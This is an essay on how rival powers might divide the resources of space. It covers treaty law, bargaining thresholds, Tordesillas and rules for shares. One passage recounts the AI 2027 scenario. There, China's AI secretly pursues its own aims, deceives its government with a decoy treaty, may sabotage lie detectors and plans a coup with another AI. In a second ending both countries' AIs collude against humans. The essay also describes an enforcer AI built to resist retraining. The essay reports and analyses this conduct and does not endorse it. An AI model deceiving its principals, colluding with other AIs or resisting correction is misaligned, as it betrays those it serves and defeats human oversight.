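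Lawyers disagree about whether Article II covers what people dig up. On the narrow reading, no country may own the Moon, but a company may own the ice it mines there, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. On the wider reading, the ban covers the resources too. *Race for Space Law*, Ari's article for ChinaTalk, says early drafts of the treaty suggest that its drafters intended the wider reading. However, the Moon rocks that American astronauts brought back in 1969 became NASA's property.

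The United States has adopted the narrow reading. A 2015 law lets American companies own and sell what they extract in space, and states that this is not a claim to territory. Luxembourg, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Liechtenstein have since passed laws on property rights in space, according to Ari. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, state that extracting resources can comply with the treaty. By January 2025, 53 countries had signed them. If enough countries act on the same reading and believe the law permits them to, that reading may become customary international law.

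The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter but has little effect. It calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and would have its members set up an international system for mining once mining becomes feasible. It also covers the rest of the solar system except Earth. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, China and Russia never joined. In 2020 Trump signed an order that rejected the agreement and said the United States does not regard space as a global commons.

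China prefers to make rules through the United Nations, where it has a lot of influence, according to Ari. It has criticised the Artemis Accords as an American attempt to set rules for everyone. Ari expects China to avoid passing its own law on space property for now, because one might limit the state's ownership of what Chinese missions find. China and Russia also plan a joint research station on the Moon. The Space Review's *Space isn't all about the "race"* reports that 13 other countries had joined the project by late 2024. No country had then joined both the station and the Accords, but Thailand and Senegal have since done so.

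An order Trump signed in December 2025 aims for an American Moon landing by 2028 and the beginnings of a permanent base there by 2030. China wants to land its first astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Both countries take part in a UN working group on space resources, but treaty-making there is slow, as The Space Review points out. A 2011 American law also bars NASA from spending money on cooperation with China without Congress's approval. When the two governments announced their AI talks in the autumn of 2026, they mentioned accidents, testing and military decisions, but not space.

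### What does the law leave open, and who could enforce it?

The narrow reading of Article II works well for a company that mines a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not if machines can mine a whole planet. A country that mined all of Mercury and owned everything it extracted would have taken the planet without ever claiming sovereignty over it. The treaty doesn't specify how much use amounts to appropriation.

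The treaty also has no specific rule about sunlight. A swarm of collectors could orbit the Sun without touching any planet, and a country keeps ownership of the objects it launches. Other countries could object that the swarm occupied space and blocked light they were entitled to use. The treaty requires governments to take account of each other's interests and to consult before doing something that might cause harmful interference, but it doesn't require them to reach agreement.

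No court or police force can make a great power comply with the Outer Space Treaty. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides accept its authority, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto action by the UN Security Council. A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. That year would be a small part of the time Armstrong and Sandberg's robots would need for the project.

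The only likely enforcers are therefore rival states with rockets, and they could act effectively only while the leader's industry in space was still small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that clear rules would still help, because other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if a grab for resources obviously broke the law. Under the present treaty, they might spend those early years arguing about whether the grab was legal.

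## Would rival powers agree to divide space, and who would get a share?

Two rival powers could agree to divide the solar system instead of fighting over it. The main reason to expect an agreement is that space has so many resources. A country with a modest share would be far richer than any country has ever been, so it would have little to gain by risking a war for the rest.

Eric Drexler (2018) made this argument to a London audience in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose countries A and B each have half the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and A takes 90 per cent of the new total, B loses 70 per cent of what it had and has good reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold and A takes the same share, B still ends up with 200 times what it had.

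A also has less reason to be greedy. An even split would give it 1,000 times what it had. Taking 90 per cent would not double that, and the attempt might start a war. Drexler therefore thinks each side would do best to aim for a division that the other finds reasonably fair.

### When would fighting pay?

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is a billion times what each of two powers has today. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in a power's resources is worth the same to it. The value of an outcome is then

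$$v = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{resources afterwards}}{\text{resources today}}\right)$$

The whole prize is worth 9 and half of it is worth 8.7. A power that fights and loses stays at today's level, which is worth 0. If p is its chance of winning, war is worth 9p on average. That is more than 8.7 only if p is above about 97 per cent, and few leaders would ever be that sure of winning.

If value instead rises in proportion to resources, half of them are worth half as much as all of them, and a power expects to gain more by fighting than by accepting half if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. War also kills people and destroys property, so the actual threshold is higher in both cases.

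The logarithm may even exaggerate the appeal of taking everything. Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that most people would be much more eager to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although the two gains are equal on a logarithmic scale. Some desires can also be fully satisfied, and two countries can use the same medical discovery without either having less of it.

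But some people want things that have no natural limit. A ruler who wanted to fill the universe with as many happy people, or as many temples, as possible would value galaxies roughly in proportion to their number, and an AI might do the same. Such rulers could still agree to divide space, because a deal would spare them the losses of war. However, each would insist on a share about equal to its chance of winning, and would want to renegotiate whenever that chance rose.

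The size of the prize matters less than one might expect. With the logarithm, and a prize R times what each power has now, fighting pays only if

$$p > \frac{\log_{10}(R/2)}{\log_{10}R}$$

| Prize, as a multiple of what each power has now | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 95% |
| 1 billion | 97% |

So most of the effect comes from the first thousandfold, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone reaching another galaxy. It also doesn't depend much on how badly the loser fares. If a defeated power kept only a thousandth of what it has now, defeat would be worth −3, and the threshold would rise only to 97.5 per cent.

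It matters more that leaders decide on the whole prize at once, a condition Drexler's essay calls important to the argument. Suppose instead that growth comes in small steps, and that two powers with one unit each expect their total to grow from 2 to 3. Splitting the growth evenly gives each of them 1.5, and seizing all of it gives the winner 2. Fighting is then the better choice for a power whose chance of winning is above 58 per cent. Peace might therefore be less likely if expansion into space is slow than if it is sudden and everyone expects it.

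### Some things would stay scarce

Rendall and colleagues, citing Drexler, say that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. They also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues in his article *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity.

The economist Fred Hirsch called such goods positional goods in 1976. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, defines them as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. For example, nobody can produce more paintings by a dead master. The limit can also be social, since a status symbol loses its appeal once everyone has one. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that land on Earth will become more valuable as the economy grows and machines multiply.

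The most important positional good for a great power is its rank, because only one country can be the strongest. Suppose supremacy is worth 3 points on the scale above, as much as a thousandfold increase in wealth, and an even split gives it to neither side. Victory is then worth 12 points, and a power does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 72 per cent, instead of 97. If supremacy is worth 9 points, as much as the whole prize, the threshold falls to 48 per cent.

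Territory can be positional too. Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in an age of abundance. That seems right for fish and gas, which a rich country can easily replace. But China's government doesn't want Taiwan mainly for its resources, so even a very large share of the asteroids wouldn't be a substitute for it.

Hirsch also noticed that positional goods tend to go to whoever is richest, however rich everyone else is. If A has nine times as much as B, A can outbid B for anything unique. B might therefore care about its share of the galaxies even if it never found a use for most of them.

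Drexler accepts part of this in his essay. He writes that large differences in wealth could continue while everyone lived well, but that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". In his 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. To address the problem of power, he suggests that countries might build defences that can't be used to attack, though nobody has shown how to do this. With such defences, one side's wealth would not threaten the other.

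Tyssedal's objection still allows for a bargain over space, but it means that dividing the galaxies would settle only the quarrel over wealth. A treaty would also have to reassure each power about its government and its borders on Earth, and that might be the harder part to negotiate.

### How the machines settle in *AI 2027*

One of the most detailed accounts of such a deal appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safe and ends up with an obedient superintelligence called Safer-4. China's system, DeepCent-2, secretly has aims of its own.

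In the scenario, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 negotiate in July 2028, in a process more like a game-theoretic calculation than ordinary diplomacy. Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, though the scenario doesn't give exact shares.

DeepCent-2, which China built, cares little about Earth, so it will let the Americans replace China's government with a puppet state in return for a few per cent more of space. It tells China's leaders only about a decoy treaty, which seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. If the Americans tried to expose the deception and took lie-detector tests to prove it, the Chinese wouldn't trust American lie detectors, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the Chinese ones.

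Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the two superintelligences have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States, and people begin to settle the solar system.

So the deal is actually between the United States and a disobedient AI, and the Chinese state loses everything. An AI that would betray a country for a few per cent of space seems to value resources almost in proportion to their quantity, so unlike the parties to Drexler's bargain, it gets no special benefit from a guaranteed half. It settles because it is the weaker side and can still get something.

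The scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation, so it shows only that some forecasters found such a deal plausible. In the other ending, both countries' AI systems are disobedient and agree to support each other's interests against humans.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, sets out the same team's recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe this as a verified deal that spreads the technology's power widely and keeps everything reversible. It would give people more than a decade to discuss space themselves instead of leaving it to two AI systems.

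### Other suggested shares

Very few people have given specific shares for a division of space, and most of those who have were writing fiction. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China wins the race, keeps the solar system and takes 95 per cent of the galaxies. It gives the other 5 per cent to people in the rest of the world, excluding some it blames for reckless or unethical behaviour. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the 5 per cent comes to about one galaxy for every seven people outside China.

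This is a gift from the winner rather than a negotiated agreement. Each recipient would have billions of stars but no way to object if China changed its mind.

A comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a treaty between AIs that would let one use up to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another up to 50 per cent. The rest would go to people through markets in which, for example, companies could buy the right to mine asteroids. A third AI would govern Earth and enforce the limits with robotic police.

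### What if one side is much stronger?

In the worked example, both powers get half. Suppose instead that one of them has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war and the other has 10 per cent. With the logarithm, a power whose chance of winning is q prefers peace if its share s is at least

$$s = 10^{9(q-1)}$$

The stronger power should accept any share of space above about 13 per cent. The weaker one should accept any share above about eight billionths, which is eight times what it has today. Almost any division would therefore be better for both sides than war.

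That makes peace more likely, but it doesn't make the division fair. The stronger power could offer a millionth of space and expect its rival to accept, although people often reject offers they find insulting, even when accepting would leave them better off. A standard solution to such problems, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here it would give the stronger power about 89 per cent, but nothing forces the stronger power to follow it.

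The weaker side would do best to negotiate early. In discussing which challenges can wait for superintelligence, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know which position they will occupy. Drexler similarly hopes that unofficial talks will produce draft agreements in advance, for leaders to adopt when AI has visibly changed the world.

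In 2026 rival powers already have some idea who would win, since the United States leads in AI and expects to stay ahead. But a lead of several months may not last, and American leaders can't be sure that they will control what they build. They might give up part of what they would probably win as insurance against losing the lead or losing control of their AI.

### Would the parties keep their promises?

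A treaty signed before superintelligence faces the commitment problem, because a power that later became much stronger could take back what it had conceded. Patell and Guest note that states usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings. A division of space could do the same if it happened in stages, but only while each side could still stop the other. Each power might open a new mining region only after inspectors had confirmed that the other was keeping to its own, so that cheating early would put the later stages at risk.

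Inspectors could probably see large projects in the solar system, because a vast swarm of solar collectors would block sunlight and give off heat. Small launchers would be much harder to detect. On Armstrong and Sandberg's most optimistic figures, a cheat who secretly diverted one millionth of the Sun's output could launch probes at half the speed of light to every galaxy within range in about 57 years. The probes would take millions of years to arrive, so the other side might not know until it found the galaxies occupied.

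Distance also makes punishment slow. If someone broke the treaty in the Andromeda galaxy, any response from Earth would arrive at least five million years after the violation. The enforcers would therefore have to travel with the settlers. Each probe could carry an AI that both powers had approved and instructed to keep to the agreed boundaries.

Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI could let countries make binding commitments. *AI 2027* describes how this might work on Earth:

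1. The two superintelligences design a third, Consensus-1, which puts enforcing the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it.
2. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1.
3. The United States and China gradually replace their old chips at the same pace, while monitoring each other, so that neither gains by backing out.
4. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

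Neither side has to trust the other, and inspectors don't have to find every chip. If one country backed out after treaty-enforcing machines had replaced 30 per cent of its infrastructure, it would have to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. The machines would also search for hidden data centres.

The plan solves the commitment problem by assuming that people can build an AI that will reliably follow a treaty and resist all later changes. That is a harder problem, and nobody today knows how to solve it. Governments would also depend on AI systems to tell them what they were signing, and in the scenario DeepCent-2 exploits this dependence to cheat China. A hidden flaw in Consensus-1 would affect both countries at once.

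If the plan worked, the treaty might be almost impossible to amend, which is a form of lock-in. The negotiators would be making rules for galaxies nobody had visited, on behalf of people not yet born. They could allow amendments, but then the stronger power could press for changes that favor it.

### The Treaty of Tordesillas

Two powers have agreed to divide unexplored territory before. In 1494, two years after Columbus crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. They drew a line from pole to pole 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, so that new lands to the west would belong to Spain and those to the east to Portugal. Neither knew what was there. Brazil turned out to extend east of the line, and Portugal claimed it after a Portuguese fleet landed there in 1500.

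The two parties kept to the treaty reasonably well. Compliance was hard to verify because sailors couldn't measure longitude accurately, so nobody knew exactly where the line was. Both kingdoms claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia, and argued for years before making another deal in 1529, in which Spain gave up its claim for 350,000 gold ducats. Both sides also cheated. Spain colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side, and Portuguese settlers spread far west of the line in South America. But the kingdoms avoided a major war over their colonies for well over a century, partly because they had the same king from 1580 to 1640.

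The treaty had much less effect on countries that hadn't signed it. According to a famous story, Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies on land the treaty had given to Spain. In the 17th century the Dutch took over most of the Moluccas, including islands that Portugal had paid Spain to stop claiming. The peoples who already lived in the divided lands had no say, and many of them suffered terribly.

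Space differs because, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives there. Latecomers might also find it harder to get a share if the first settlers of a star system can defend it easily. But the other countries on Earth would be in much the same position as France was. An agreement that gave everything to the United States and China would leave out Russia, India, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons and could threaten launch sites while the new industry was still small.

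Including them would take little from the two leading powers. If those two gave a fifth of space to everyone else and kept 40 per cent each, each would have 8.6 points on the logarithmic scale instead of 8.7. Each would then prefer to fight the other only if its chance of winning were above 96 per cent, rather than 97. Even if they gave away four fifths and kept a tenth each, the threshold would be 89 per cent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States look for credible ways to commit itself to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries feel less need to race.

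### Who would have a claim?

A treaty that included everyone would need a rule for setting the shares, which would vary enormously depending on the rule chosen, as this table shows. The table's first row uses CFR's figures for computing power in May 2025.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI computing power | 75% | 15% | Part of the last 10% | Almost nothing |
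| Equally among UN members | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Equally among people | 4% | 17% | 18% | 0.0001% |

If space were divided according to power, the strongest countries would gain little by overturning the result. But if countries know that their strength on a certain date will fix their shares forever, they have a reason to arm and race until that date. The rule also offers nothing to people who happen to live in weak countries.

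Giving every state an equal share would match the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India. Equal shares would also encourage countries to split up, and would leave the wealth with governments that might not pass it on to their citizens.

Equal shares for people seem fairer, and they would give everyone alive about two and a half galaxies, but it is hard to decide who counts as a person. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), a paper on how people should treat AI systems that have interests of their own. Such a mind could copy itself. If one digital mind became two and the total kept doubling every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days and, if each counted as a person, have a claim to most of space.

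A treaty could give shares only to people alive on a certain date, but then every child and every digital mind that came later would depend on those people's generosity. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and a strict utilitarian might therefore give those minds everything. As a compromise, they suggest giving 99.99 per cent of resources to such minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find the result at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything.

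The logarithm used above gives a lower value. If resources grew a billionfold, humanity's 0.01 per cent would be 100,000 times what it has today, which is worth 5 points out of 9. For that share to be 90 per cent as good as having everything, people's desires would have to be satisfied sooner than the logarithm implies, or resources would have to grow far more than a billionfold, and both are possible.

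Another approach is to give shares to those who contributed to the superintelligence. The company that built it would have a claim, but so would the company's investors, the firms that made the chips, the taxpayers who paid for earlier research and the writers whose work was used in training. Nobody has a good way to measure these contributions, so in practice the rule would probably favour whoever owned the AI.

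*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes limiting this by having AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In an illustrative version, a company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 10 per cent of world output would give away about 18 per cent of them, or $1.8 trillion a year in today's economy. Companies might agree because none expects to earn so much. But the clause covers only profits, and a company or government that took a planet directly might not report any.

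In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn give a different reason for including everyone. People all over the world will face the dangers of superintelligence whether or not they agreed to its development, so they should all get some of the benefit as compensation. For most people, this seems a stronger basis for claiming a share than having contributed to superintelligence. A farmer in Malawi did nothing to build the system, but would die with everyone else if it went badly wrong.

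Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also recommend "magnanimity", by which they mean satisfying a wide range of wishes that would take only a tiny fraction of total resources, such as a good income for everyone. A third aim, continuity, is to respect existing arrangements to a reasonable extent. With the resources of space, these principles would conflict less than they do today. If space made the economy a billion times larger, a thousandth of it could give every person an enormous income, and the leading powers could keep nearly all the rest.

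People may also want different parts of space for different reasons, so dividing it equally would be wasteful. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, examines how people with different moral views could trade. For example, one group might care mostly about preserving Earth and its traditions, while another wants as many flourishing lives as possible, wherever they are. If the first took the solar system and the second took distant galaxies, each could get almost everything it wanted.

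Someone with no power at the start has nothing to offer in such trades, however good their moral views. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a group that wanted a larger share might threaten to create something the others found horrible, such as vast numbers of suffering minds. Giving in would reward the threat, but if the others refused, the group might carry it out. A treaty would need to ban such threats and provide some way to stop them.

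The remaining option is to divide only a little of space now and reserve the rest. The powers could, for example, share the inner solar system and forbid anyone to launch probes to other stars until a later conference agrees on rules. They would lose very little by waiting, because the expansion of space puts galaxies out of reach so slowly. Forethought lists space governance and explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work early on a legal framework for property claims in space.

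With a reserve, today's governments would not have to decide what their descendants, or other kinds of minds, should have. The agreement would also be easier to sign, because nobody would have to give up a claim. But a single secret launch could break it permanently, so somebody would have to monitor the whole solar system for as long as the agreement lasted. And if one country had become far stronger than the others by the time of the conference, it might see no reason to attend.
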